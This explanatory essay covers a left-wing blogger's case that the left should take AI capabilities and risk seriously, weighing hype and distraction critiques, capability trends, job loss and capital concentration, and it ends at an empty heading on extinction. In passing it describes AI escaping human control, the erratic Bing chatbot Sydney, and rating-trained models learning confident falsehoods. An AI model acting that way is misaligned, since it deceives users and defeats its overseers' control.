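# Philosophy Bear's argument that the political left should take AI risk seriously

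## Who Philosophy Bear is and what the left was saying about AI

Philosophy Bear is the pen name of a left-wing essayist on the newsletter platform Substack who argues that the political left is wrong about artificial intelligence. Many left-wing writers treat AI as hype or as a distraction from real politics. Philosophy Bear argues that mocking the technology will not stop it. The essayist thinks AI systems work better than those writers admit, expects them to put a great many people out of work, and takes seriously the possibility that a more advanced system could escape human control.

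Others have made the same complaint, including the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who likens the left's attitude to the right's denial of climate change twenty years ago in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. Philosophy Bear, though, was writing about language models before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Much of that early work is philosophy about what it would take for a program to understand anything and why human values are so hard to write down.

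### The writer

AI is only one of their subjects. In the autumn of 2025 Philosophy Bear (2025) also published a defence of fare-dodging by poor passengers and a post on whether speech can be violence. In *ChatGPT understands language* they call themself a philosopher with an interest in language and AI. They copy some of their posts to the Effective Altruism Forum and to LessWrong, a discussion site where worry about advanced AI is common. On LessWrong they pick out the pieces with "special relevance to this community". A fair part of this left-wing writer's work on AI has therefore gone to readers who already believed AI was dangerous but may have been sceptical of the left.

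Philosophy Bear is clearly on the left. In *The current AI strategic landscape* they describe a lifetime of campaigning for economic equality and lower emissions, against governments and corporations together, and declare "zero interest in pretending to be conservative". Elsewhere they mention having published figures showing that the average wages of American production and non-supervisory workers, after inflation, had not risen since 1964. When critics wanted to include benefits such as healthcare premiums, Philosophy Bear argued that counting wages alone was fairer.

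Philosophy Bear explains their outlook most fully in "Ask Bear Anything", a post answering readers' questions. They are a consequentialist, meaning that they judge acts and policies by their results, and the results they care about are mostly the welfare of sentient beings. They hold an objective list view of welfare, on which some things make a life go better whether or not the person enjoys or desires them.

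One reader asked about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and was an early backer of work on AI risk. The reader was slightly wary of the movement's AI organisations and very wary of the futurist culture around them. Philosophy Bear says they are not a joiner by nature, but they broadly support the movement's work on AI, animal welfare and disease, and think its direct effects have been remarkably good. They are frightened by the wider "tech nerd sphere", and give the billionaire investor Peter Thiel as an example. They think effective altruism gives people who do not fit into existing left-wing frameworks a way into a broad humanitarianism, and that those people would not turn out any better without it. Philosophy Bear would rather work out how to reach effective altruists than judge the movement.

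Another reader wondered whether speeding up capitalism might be a way to get beyond it. Philosophy Bear answered that people often wrongly equate faster capitalism with faster technological growth. Philosophy Bear favours faster technological growth, except in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and some biotechnology, but treats faster capitalism as a separate matter. This distinction lets them oppose one line of research without opposing machines in general, and attack the companies without having to claim that the companies' products are useless.

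Philosophy Bear told a reader who asked about their research habits that AI is useful but "cannot be trusted to be actually accurate". They still use it. At the start of one October 2025 post, they say that AI wrote one of its paragraphs and that they edited it lightly.

Their writings on AI since 2022 include:

- 2022: *Regarding Blake Lemoine’s claim that LaMDA is ‘sentient’, he might be right*, on whether a Google language model might contain something a little like persons.
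- By early 2023: *The AI Control Problem in a wider intellectual context*, on why nobody can turn human values into rules for a machine.
- Winter of 2022–23: *ChatGPT understands language*, on whether a system can learn about the world from text alone.
- Early 2023: a LessWrong repost prompted by the erratic behaviour of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing.
- 24 October 2025: a brief comment in which Philosophy Bear expects AI to cost jobs whether or not the investment in it is a bubble.
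- 8 November 2025: "Capitalist strategy when capital doesn't need capitalists anymore", on the redundancy of capitalists.

Philosophy Bear gathered the earlier pieces into a free online collection. Their essay "You're not going to stop AI by pretending to be unimpressed by it" attacks the phrase "autocomplete on steroids", and their essay on strategy describes their campaigning.

### The terms of the argument

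A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to be useful. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the best-known example. In the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text, such as "the capital of France is", and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across billions or trillions of tokens.

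After that comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer it towards answers they prefer. In *The left is missing out on AI*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans points out that this changes the target from the word most likely to appear next on the internet to the response a person would like best. Newer "reasoning" models also learn to work through a problem step by step before they answer. None of this settles whether an LLM has a world model, an internal representation of how things in the world are related that it can use to make predictions. Philosophy Bear thinks LLMs probably have one.

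In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism, and the x-risk*, a journalist summarises their cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. The summary says the leading AI companies aim to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It reports that many researchers expect AGI to set off an explosion in capabilities, ending in systems far more powerful than humans. Even systems that stayed at human level, it adds, would probably be wildly profitable to run, and the more valuable they became, the harder it would be to rein in their developers.

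Alignment, or the control problem, is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend and do not harm them. Philosophy Bear explains it with a genie that bears no ill will but grants every wish by the most direct route. If you ask for a tonne of gold, it appears on top of you. In *The AI Control Problem in a wider intellectual context*, they argue that alignment is difficult because people can usually recognise a good outcome but cannot write down rules that would pick it out. They call concepts like this "thick", though philosophers more often use that word for terms such as "cruel", which describe and judge at once. Even "bachelor" is hard to define. The textbook definition, an unmarried adult male, seems to include the pope, and also a man who has twelve children and has been in a loving relationship for thirty years.

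Their best example comes from law. In 1949 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a group of trapped explorers who killed and ate one of their number to survive, under a statute that says anyone who willfully takes a life must die. Some conservative jurists have held that the statute plainly requires the explorers' execution. The left replies that, read so literally, it also requires the execution of the executioner, and then of the executioner's executioner. Nobody reads it that way, because judges interpret the text with judgment, which a machine that follows its instructions to the letter lacks.

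This picture fits a machine with a written goal better than it fits an LLM, since nobody programs an LLM with a set of rules for being helpful. Instead, people rate its answers, which only requires them to recognize a good answer when they see one. But a model trained on ratings learns what raters approve of, and people sometimes approve of confident falsehoods. There is still a gap between what people want and what the model pursues, but it is harder to see.

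An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. In the second case, people could go on living, perhaps comfortably, but they would no longer make the large decisions about their world and could not regain the power to make them. The people who worry about this mostly imagine an AI like the genie, but far more powerful and with a goal that humans happen to obstruct, rather than an AI that hates people.

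AI ethics and AI safety are two research and campaigning communities, the first centred on present harms such as bias and surveillance, the second on loss of control and catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names were synonyms until a few months before giving a talk on AI safety in November 2022. In the talk, Aaronson said that the two communities "despise each other" and compared them to the feuding Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. Häggström (2024), who recounts this, considers the comparison exaggerated but truer than one might wish. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), one faction talks about safety, another about ethics or integrity, and others about security or economics, and a listener can often infer a speaker's motives from the word they choose. *AI Risks* calls the people who fear extinction "The Doomsayers".

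The feud matters for the left because bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers were already left-wing causes. A socialist who became interested in AI through those issues would probably have first heard of existential risk as the other camp's idea, backed by tech money. Philosophy Bear sees signs that the two camps are now moving closer together.

### Hype and distraction

The hype critique is the view that AI's abilities are greatly exaggerated, mainly by those who sell it. Its proponents argue that an LLM produces plausible text without understanding it, and that companies that need investors have a strong incentive to call this intelligence. They still see real harm, because employers who believe the exaggeration will fire people and replace them with systems that cannot do their jobs.

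Opponents tend to leave out that last sentence. The science fiction writer and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls AI a word-guessing program and also expects bosses to fire productive workers because of it. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna call artificial intelligence "a con" in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, and predict that it will make people's jobs worse without replacing them. Bender and three other researchers also wrote the 2021 paper that named LLMs "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability as a parrot repeats sounds. Scholars have cited that paper around 8,000 times.

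Kagan-Kans found versions of the view in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1. This is good evidence that the view was nearly standard among left-wing magazines by early 2026, but weaker evidence about the left as a whole. Kagan-Kans was collecting quotations to argue against the people quoted, and *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, a critical reply, describes Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter. Kagan-Kans also concedes that left-of-centre politicians were doing better than the intellectuals, with Senator Bernie Sanders already warning about AI's dangers.

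Velcro City's *bear discovers fire*, a blogger's reply to Philosophy Bear, is a more useful source for the left's own critique of AI than a hostile summary. The blogger argues that an LLM can at most model language as people use it, and that language is a poor and disputed map of the world. The blogger also discounts high test scores because the companies set and mark the tests themselves.

The distraction critique is the view that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI companies do now. Its proponents say that people with money and power decide what AI is used for, and that stories about a machine with a will of its own make those people easier to overlook. AI is already being used to watch workers and cut their pay while the public wonders whether it will enslave humanity.

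Horning (2023) made a Marxist version of the argument in *‘AI’ and the quest to redefine workers’ autonomy*, published in the Australian left-wing magazine Overland. Horning considers the phrase "artificial intelligence" ideological because it suggests a technology that develops for its own reasons, outside human political struggles. Horning argues that power is a relation between social classes, not a property of machines, and that asking what AI wants therefore moves the harm that capital does into a speculative future.

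A person can hold either critique without the other. A trade unionist may believe that AI can already do much of an office's work, and for that reason resent parliament spending time on extinction. A computer scientist may think LLMs are a badly oversold dead end but still fear what some later kind of AI could do, and so not see planning for catastrophe as a distraction. Proof that the systems are capable would therefore not answer Horning's argument about class and power, and showing that present and future harms come from the same companies would not persuade someone who thinks the products barely work.

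The two often appear together, since a machine that cannot do an office job is unlikely to be able to seize power. Velcro City combines them in one sentence: "Generative systems are not paperclip-maximisers in waiting; they are weaving machines." The paperclip maximiser is a standard example from AI safety of an AI that is told to make paperclips and consumes the world to make more of them. The weaving machines are the ones the Luddites smashed, though those machines did work.

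## Whether AI's abilities are real or hype

### The case for hype

The hype critique is strongest when it starts from the fact that the LLMs that began this argument learned from text alone. A child learns the word "cup" while holding one, but the model gets only the word and the words that tend to surround it. *ChatGPT understands language* quotes at length the essayist Freddie de Boer, who grants that ChatGPT passes a test of common sense but says its output is a matter of association, with no theory of the world behind it. Text also leaves a lot out, and if it is a poor record of the world, even a perfect model of text would be a poor model of the world. One reader of *ChatGPT understands language* gave the example of assembly instructions, which can be baffling in words but obvious in a simple diagram.

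The blogger at Velcro City thinks an unbroken run of top test scores should look suspicious, because AI firms run the tests themselves. The blogger compares one well-known test for language models to an IQ test, which on this view measures only how good someone is at taking IQ tests. The suspicion is reasonable, since these firms have products to sell.

Philosophy Bear asks the sceptics, "What numbers must I show you to make you take this seriously?" The blogger answers that an S-curve always looks exponential to someone in the middle of it, and that Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips steadily improve, was really a sales pitch. An S-curve follows something like f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−kt)), where L is a ceiling. Far below the ceiling, it looks almost the same as exponential growth at rate k. The growth rate is k(1 − f/L), so halfway to the ceiling it has fallen to half its early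 value. Someone who suspects an S-curve should therefore check whether doubling times are getting longer.

### Three objections to "autocomplete on steroids"

Philosophy Bear wrote "You're not going to stop AI by pretending to be unimpressed by it" in response to a remark on a podcast of the "dirtbag left", a deliberately rude strand of American socialism. Velcro City quotes the piece's objections to the remark one by one.

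The first is that the phrase misdescribes a model that has been through reinforcement learning from human feedback. On the internet, one quiz question often follows another, so a pure predictor given "What is the capital of France?" might well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?" Further training steers the model towards "Paris", because people prefer that answer. Ball (2024) likewise thought reinforcement learning was proving the "glorified autocomplete" line wrong, in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*.

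Philosophy Bear's second objection is that the phrase leaves out why prediction turned out to be so useful. If a text contains a hard exam question followed by the word "Answer", a program that predicts the next words well has to produce the answer. With very little setup, such a program can do reasoning that people find useful.

The third objection matters most for the dispute about hype. Philosophy Bear argues that a model of likely next words may also contain a model of how the world works, and that past a certain point, predicting the next word requires understanding the world, at least in a functional sense. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with the last word of an Agatha Christie mystery.

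Suppose a story has six suspects and ends with the detective naming the murderer, who is the gardener. A program that has learned only that a suspect's name comes next can do no better than give each one a probability of one in six. Training penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so this program's penalty is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A program with some internal record of who was in which room can rule out three suspects with alibis, which reduces the penalty to 1.6 bits. A better program also connects the muddy boots in chapter two with the gardener's lie in chapter nine and gives the gardener a probability of 95 per cent, so its penalty is less than 0.1 bits. Training adjusts a program's parameters to lower the penalty. Over millions of stories, reports and arguments, this favours internal machinery for tracking people, places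 and motives.

This shows that training pushes a program towards building a world model, but not that the program always builds one. It might have memorised the ending from a plot summary, or learned that the murderer in murder mysteries is usually the person nobody suspects. Those shortcuts fail on a new story that breaks the pattern, so the most informative tests use questions whose answers nobody had written down.

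Philosophy Bear was already making this argument before ChatGPT, in *Recent advances in natural language processing* (2019), which held that modelling is transitive, so that a program with a good model of some text also has a model of whatever the text describes. The example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the blogger Scott Alexander had trained on chess games written out as strings of moves. GPT-2 had never seen a board, but the patterns in the notation match the rules of the game. Philosophy Bear admitted not knowing whether GPT-2 could analyse a position or had only memorised openings. Researchers later trained a language model on legal move sequences from the board game Othello and argued that it had developed a model of the board. *Does AI understand the world* calls this a compelling demonstration.

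The transitivity rule doesn't hold for all models. A list of the ink colours on the London Tube map is, in a sense, a model of the map, but nobody could use it to find their way around London. *ChatGPT understands language* adds the condition that each model must be "sufficiently faithful", and much of the disagreement is about whether text and LLMs meet it. Philosophy Bear also imagines VisionPredictor, a program that predicts the next patches of colour in a film. Most people would accept that such a program had formed some notion of chairs and trees, and Philosophy Bear sees no reason to treat words differently. One reader replied that people learn by acting on the world as well as by watching it.

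In early 2023, another reader gave ChatGPT a physics problem in which a one-kilogram cube moving at four metres per second hits a ten-kilogram coffee table. ChatGPT wrote down a suitable formula for the table's speed but got four metres per second, when the formula gives about 0.36. Errors of this kind fit a third reader's distinction between having an inaccurate model of the world and having none.

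### Blake Lemoine and the simulated persons

In 2022 Philosophy Bear applied the idea to people. Google had put Blake Lemoine, an engineer, on leave, and he was claiming that LaMDA, one of its language models, was sentient. Philosophy Bear thought sentience too elusive and asked about personhood instead. LaMDA might predict a writer's next words by simulating the writer's beliefs, desires and emotions, meaning only that parts of the model affect one another in the same pattern as those mental states do. According to one popular theory in psychology, people predict each other this way. If a simulation of a person becomes a person once it is complex and faithful enough, LaMDA could contain what Philosophy Bear called "persons lite", perhaps a new one for every token.

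Philosophy Bear argues that LaMDA's simulations of people differ from real people mainly in degree, although they very probably fall short of personhood. Any person would be a simulation inside LaMDA, not LaMDA itself. The argument does not depend on anything LaMDA said about itself. When a reader objected that nobody playing Napoleon in a parlour game briefly becomes Napoleon, Philosophy Bear replied that a vastly better imitator would create a being psychologically similar to Napoleon.

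Philosophy Bear admits that little supports this. Neural networks can represent things that interact, but the rest of the case is mostly "an argument from the poverty of imagination", meaning that it is hard to imagine how else a program could produce such human language. Philosophy Bear calls such arguments "always weak", and their own record supports this. In the 2019 essay, they recalled their mistaken assumption that a computer would need something like sight and hearing before it could handle language well.

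A reader can accept the third objection without accepting the idea of simulated persons, because a program can track who was in the library without containing a simulated detective.

### Velcro City's reply

The blogger gives up the point about further training almost at once, after wondering whether ordinary autocomplete doesn't learn from feedback too. On question answering, Velcro City asks what it is good for. The blogger has challenged AI enthusiasts on LinkedIn to name one job it will replace and has never had a reply. That is a fair thing to ask someone selling software, but a program can be able to reason before anyone has worked out how to make money from it. (The essay's fourth objection concerns jobs, and the blogger meets it with Cory Doctorow's line about bosses who fall for the sales pitch.)

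The first part of the reply to the world-model objection is that nobody understands what happens inside these systems, so a philosopher has no business finding a world model there. This weakens the LaMDA essay, which relies heavily on what "we can't rule out". It does much less damage to Philosophy Bear's complaint that the slogan "autocomplete on steroids" gives people false confidence that they know what is inside. If nobody understands these systems, nobody can know that they are only autocomplete. The second part is the blogger's view that language is a bad and contested map of the world. Philosophy Bear had already conceded that everyday language fits the world much more loosely than chess notation fits chess. But a bad map can still be useful, and we can only find out how bad this one is by trying to use it.

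Velcro City also points out that Philosophy Bear illustrates blog posts with the technology they fear. The blogger suspects that AI's greatest application is "autoevangelism", because the more people play with these systems, the more powerful and inevitable they seem. A commenter called Mark replied that if people who look closely at something are consistently impressed by it, that is some reason to think there is something there. I only partly agree with Mark.

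Being impressed by a chat with a program is weak evidence of its abilities if people have trained it to give answers that users like. Tasks that outsiders set and mark are better evidence, and by late 2026 there were many.

### What the systems could do by late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can do take people. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and then give models the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. A five-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do everything a person does in five hours.

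The doubling time of this horizon has shortened, whereas it should have lengthened if AI had been nearing the middle of an S-curve. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 110 days, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

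There were good reasons to expect growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons* found time horizons growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's separate study of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns either. The curve may still flatten, but Velcro City's objection doesn't indicate when, and there would be little reassurance in a curve that flattened far above human ability.

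The individual figures are less certain than the trend. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too low because a new model had already scored about 12 hours, though the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more fundamentally that no scale of AI ability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete need not mean doubling its ability. This weakens confident claims of exponential growth and of stalling progress equally.

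METR's work partly answers the complaint that AI companies mark their own work, since METR, an outside body, chose the tasks. But the companies still control much of what outsiders can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Mathematics avoids this problem. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had posed in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant of an n-by-n grid grows only as a polynomial in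 n. Valiant conjectured that this is not true of the permanent.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, where Ω means "at least some constant times". Any polynomial n^c equals exp(c log n), and log^(4/3) n eventually outgrows c log n for any constant c, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson considers this a higher standard than journals normally require.

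Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. No AI company set the problem, the models could not have copied a proof because nobody had one, and marketing cannot affect whether a proof passes the checker. Aaronson (2026) announced the result in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He meant the title as a joke about the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots", but had to explain this to people who took it as a sincere insult.

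A successful proof does not show how often similar attempts fail. Mathematics also suits AI systems unusually well because a computer can check the answers. AI systems do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

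The hype critique is wrong about what predicting words can lead to. De Boer and others inferred that LLMs would hit a low limit because they lack understanding, but there was no such limit. Whether the models understand anything is a separate matter. Mathematical symbols fit their subject almost perfectly, as chess notation fits chess, so a proof is poor evidence that a model understands grief or coffee tables. *Does AI understand the world* points out that scientists have no agreed test to tell real understanding from the appearance of it. Philosophy Bear's functional sense of understanding requires less, and it is the sense that matters to someone worried about losing a job or losing control of a machine.

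### The uses of an inaccurate slogan

Velcro City's best point still stands. The blogger concedes that "autocomplete on steroids" may be scientifically and philosophically inaccurate, but values it as an everyday metaphor that can rouse people who will never read an essay about world models. The blogger thinks it is already doing so. Velcro City also finds it tedious to keep pointing out the systems' mistakes, because arguing over how well a product works accepts its makers' terms. On this view, Philosophy Bear accepts those terms too by insisting that the product is incredible and will keep getting better, and writing like that "is to feed the fire, not to fight it".

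AI companies do raise money by promising enormous power, and a critic who confirms that promise helps them more than another press release would. But people can believe a technology is powerful and still oppose it, as campaigners against nuclear weapons did.

The slogan also becomes harder to defend as AI improves. Someone who opposes AI because they think it cannot reason must either find another objection after watching it reason or deny what they saw. Aaronson expected denials of the VP ≠ VNP proofs to go viral on Bluesky regardless of the proof checker's result.

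Philosophy Bear's claim that pretending to be unimpressed won't stop AI is hard to test. The companies kept building through years of mockery, but nobody knows what they would have done without it, and the blogger offers no evidence that calling AI autocomplete has slowed them down. That slogan might well help a union keep a bad chatbot out of an office. It is much less likely to persuade a government to restrict the most advanced systems, because a minister who believes it has no reason to act.

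## Whether AI risk distracts from the left's own concerns

Someone can accept that AI systems write software and prove theorems and still think human extinction is the wrong thing for the left to worry about.

### The case for distraction

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how companies and governments use algorithms, Müller and Spielkamp make one of the more careful versions of the case that AI risk is a distraction. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions, and to the arithmetic used to support it.

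Suppose a piece of research has a 1 per cent chance of preventing extinction, and that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 10¹², or ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive today. Even if the chance is one in a million, the expected benefit is a million lives, which is more good than almost any hospital or anti-discrimination law can do.

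Müller and Spielkamp reply that nobody has measured the 1 per cent. We know a coin's chance of landing heads from many tosses, but estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from asking experts about something that has never happened. They also deny that a benefit to other people, however large, can simply cancel a violation of someone's basic rights. They suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights abuses could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against an existential threat, but longtermists pay much less attention to that route than to misaligned AI.

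Their political complaint is that extinction is a convenient subject for AI companies. If superintelligence turns out to be controllable, the companies keep their profits, and if it kills everyone, lost profits won't matter. Worrying about it in public costs a company nothing this year. Müller and Spielkamp also point to the funding and political access behind the idea. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, put $336 million into AI safety research. Its fellowship programme also placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that Heinrich neglected present harms as a result.

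Much of the argument about future generations doesn't apply to Philosophy Bear's case. A 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people alive now already amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so there is reason to fear extinction without counting a trillion future people. Doubt about where the 1 per cent comes from is a better objection, but it applies just as much to someone who is sure the chance is tiny.

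In *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer (2025) also suspect that warning of extinction is a good sales pitch. A product that might destroy humanity must be very powerful, which attracts investors. And if the survival of the species is at stake, surveillance and the livelihoods of dock workers seem minor. They don't think this can fully explain the fear of AI, though, because plenty of people with nothing to sell are frightened too.

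Their answer comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who suggested that most fears about AI are really fears about how capitalism will use technology against us. On this reading, a person's fear of AI depends on their class. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has invested in companies that make AI weapons and calls AI an existential risk. A unionised dock worker may also fear AI, but Schmidt is far more likely to own the technology than to lose his job because of it.

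This may well be true of many people's fears, but why people fear something doesn't tell us whether it is dangerous. A building can burn down even if its landlord fears fire only because of the insurance. In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, a review in the left-wing magazine Cosmonaut, Villarreal (2025) complains that the book it reviews never takes the AI safety movement's actual arguments seriously. Villarreal also doubts the class explanation, since the movement began among isolated teenagers on internet forums, not among Silicon Valley professionals.

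Villarreal also criticizes Blix and Glimmer for spending time on errors that AI systems make about minorities, because engineers can probably fix such errors if enough people press them to. The police would then have facial recognition that works equally well on everyone, and a critic who had objected only to the errors would have no objection left. The same criticism applies to much of the left's work on present harms.

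### Jobs, with or without a bubble

Philosophy Bear's fourth objection to the phrase "autocomplete on steroids", which Velcro City quotes, is that it won't be very comforting once the technology has replaced everyone whose job can be done by receiving text and responding with text. That includes translators, claims handlers and many lawyers. The blogger adds that philosophy is about as pure an example as there is.

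When a reader frightened by these essays asked what to train for, Philosophy Bear was much more tentative. Their best guess was that people who work with their hands may be safer than white-collar workers, but they told the reader to be skeptical of any such prediction. They said AI might even increase demand for computer technicians. They did expect tens of millions of other people to face the same problems.

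Unions have reason to care about AI risk because automation can weaken even workers who still have their jobs. Blix and Glimmer describe how American screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023 and won contracts that restrict the use of AI, including a rule that studios cannot use it to replace writers. A strike works because the employer can't do without the strikers. If an AI system could have written scripts that audiences wanted to watch, the studios could have held out for much longer.

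In October 2025 Philosophy Bear published a brief comment whose title says it is hard to see how AI doesn't lead to job loss "one way or another". It opens with the observation that the massive investment in AI either is a bubble or is not. To get from that opening to that conclusion, an argument needs two more premises (numbers 2 and 3 below), and both are common in the wider debate:

1. The investment in AI is a bubble, or it is not.
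2. If it is a bubble, it will burst, and the crash will cost jobs.
3. If it is not a bubble, AI will earn what investors expect, and it will do so by replacing workers.
4. So AI will cost jobs either way.

The argument is valid, so any weakness must be in the premises. Premise 2 is fairly safe, because builders and electricians are putting up the data centres and many of them would lose their jobs if the spending stopped. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* makes the left-wing case for worrying only about that outcome. It calls fears of mass job loss from advanced AI dubious and criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for believing that chatbots can replace tens of millions of workers. On that view, Philosophy Bear's fear for people's jobs is a distraction.

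Premise 3 is shakier, because AI could also make money by helping people do more. Suppose it doubles the amount of software each programmer can write, and software becomes so cheap that customers want three times as much. Employers would then need one and a half times as many programmers, but only while the extra software still needs programmers. The more of the new work AI can do by itself, the more plausible premise 3 becomes.

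"Job loss" also means two very different things in the dilemma. After an ordinary crash, employers eventually hire again, and government spending can speed this up. If machines have taken over the work for good, a recovery won't bring the jobs back. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument and expect nothing worse than a bad recession.

Both things could also happen. Investors in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s lost fortunes, and the trains still ran.

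### Whether AI can do the job or only get you fired

Cory Doctorow also expects people to lose their jobs, but he argues in Pluralistic's *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025) that AI cannot do those jobs and that an AI salesman can convince bosses to fire people anyway. He says the companies behind the boom need a new story for investors because they already dominate their markets and have little room left to grow. He expects that when the bubble bursts, the displaced workers will have retired or given up looking for work, and nobody will be doing their old jobs. He compares AI to asbestos that we are shovelling into the walls of society for our descendants to dig out.

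In a later passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Doctorow describes the sales pitch for AI, in which the boss fires a worker, keeps half the worker's salary and gives the other half to the AI company. Doctorow doesn't believe AI can do the worker's job, but this is the same plan that premise 3 describes.

Doctorow and Philosophy Bear therefore both predict layoffs, and counting layoffs can't settle which of them is right. If Philosophy Bear is right, employers will manage without the workers they lay off, whereas if Doctorow is right, the work will go undone or get worse, and some employers will have to hire people back.

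Even the number of layoffs that AI has caused is hard to establish. MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reports more than 150,000 layoffs in the United States in October 2025, the worst October for over two decades. Companies blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts that year, but MIT FutureTech considers it too soon to tell how far AI was responsible. A speaker in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment recalls that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they wanted for other reasons. Other companies may have replaced people with AI without saying so, and layoff counts leave out graduates who were never hired.

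A long decline in hiring would support Philosophy Bear's argument somewhat better than a wave of layoffs. Employers who lay off staff because of a sales pitch may regret it within months, but those who leave posts empty for years have presumably found some way to manage. Still, a decline in hiring would not be proof, because employers also stop hiring when they have taken on too many people or when borrowing becomes expensive.

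An economist interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* says it is very hard to attribute job losses to a technology even after the fact. Past figures are also a poor guide to the next few years, because AI systems are improving so quickly. "AI cannot do your job" was true of nearly every office job in 2023, but it becomes less true with each new model.

Employers can use AI against their staff without firing anyone. On a web page introducing their book *Why We Fear AI*, Blix expects cheaper skills, lower wages and more insecure gig work if nobody restrains the companies. An employer can push wages down just by making workers easy to replace, which would not appear in layoff counts.

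### Capital without capitalists

In November 2025 Philosophy Bear published an essay on strategy for capitalists when capital "doesn't need capitalists anymore". Philosophy Bear writes in the subtitle that many people have wondered about the coming redundancy of labourers but few have thought about the redundancy of capitalists. Other writers have discussed the redundancy of both groups.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour will give society less reason to care about people, while making those who already hold power more effective and harder to remove. Capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a possible but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break. Carvalho, an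 Oxford economist who takes AGI seriously, also makes a version of the distraction critique, arguing that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed this danger.

Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that the owners would lose as well. Once AI runs the companies, shareholders contribute nothing and hold only a legal claim on the profits, which is worth something only while the state respects it. A state fighting for its survival could seize the shares without interrupting the AI systems' work. If Borretti is right, even capitalists have a selfish reason to be careful about what they are building. Workers wouldn't necessarily gain from the seizure, since the generals and politicians who took the shares wouldn't need their labor either.

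Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, carries the objection that profit depends on selling things, and people without jobs can't buy much. Putting half the population out of work would cause a depression far deeper than the one that began in 1929, in which unemployment reached 25 per cent. Capitalists as a class therefore have good reason to fear mass unemployment, but that gives each of them little reason to keep their own workers. A company whose staff account for one ten-thousandth of the country's spending can fire them all and lose about one ten-thousandth of its sales, while saving its entire wage bill. Companies can also sell to each other, to the rich and to the state.

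### Extinction is a separate argument

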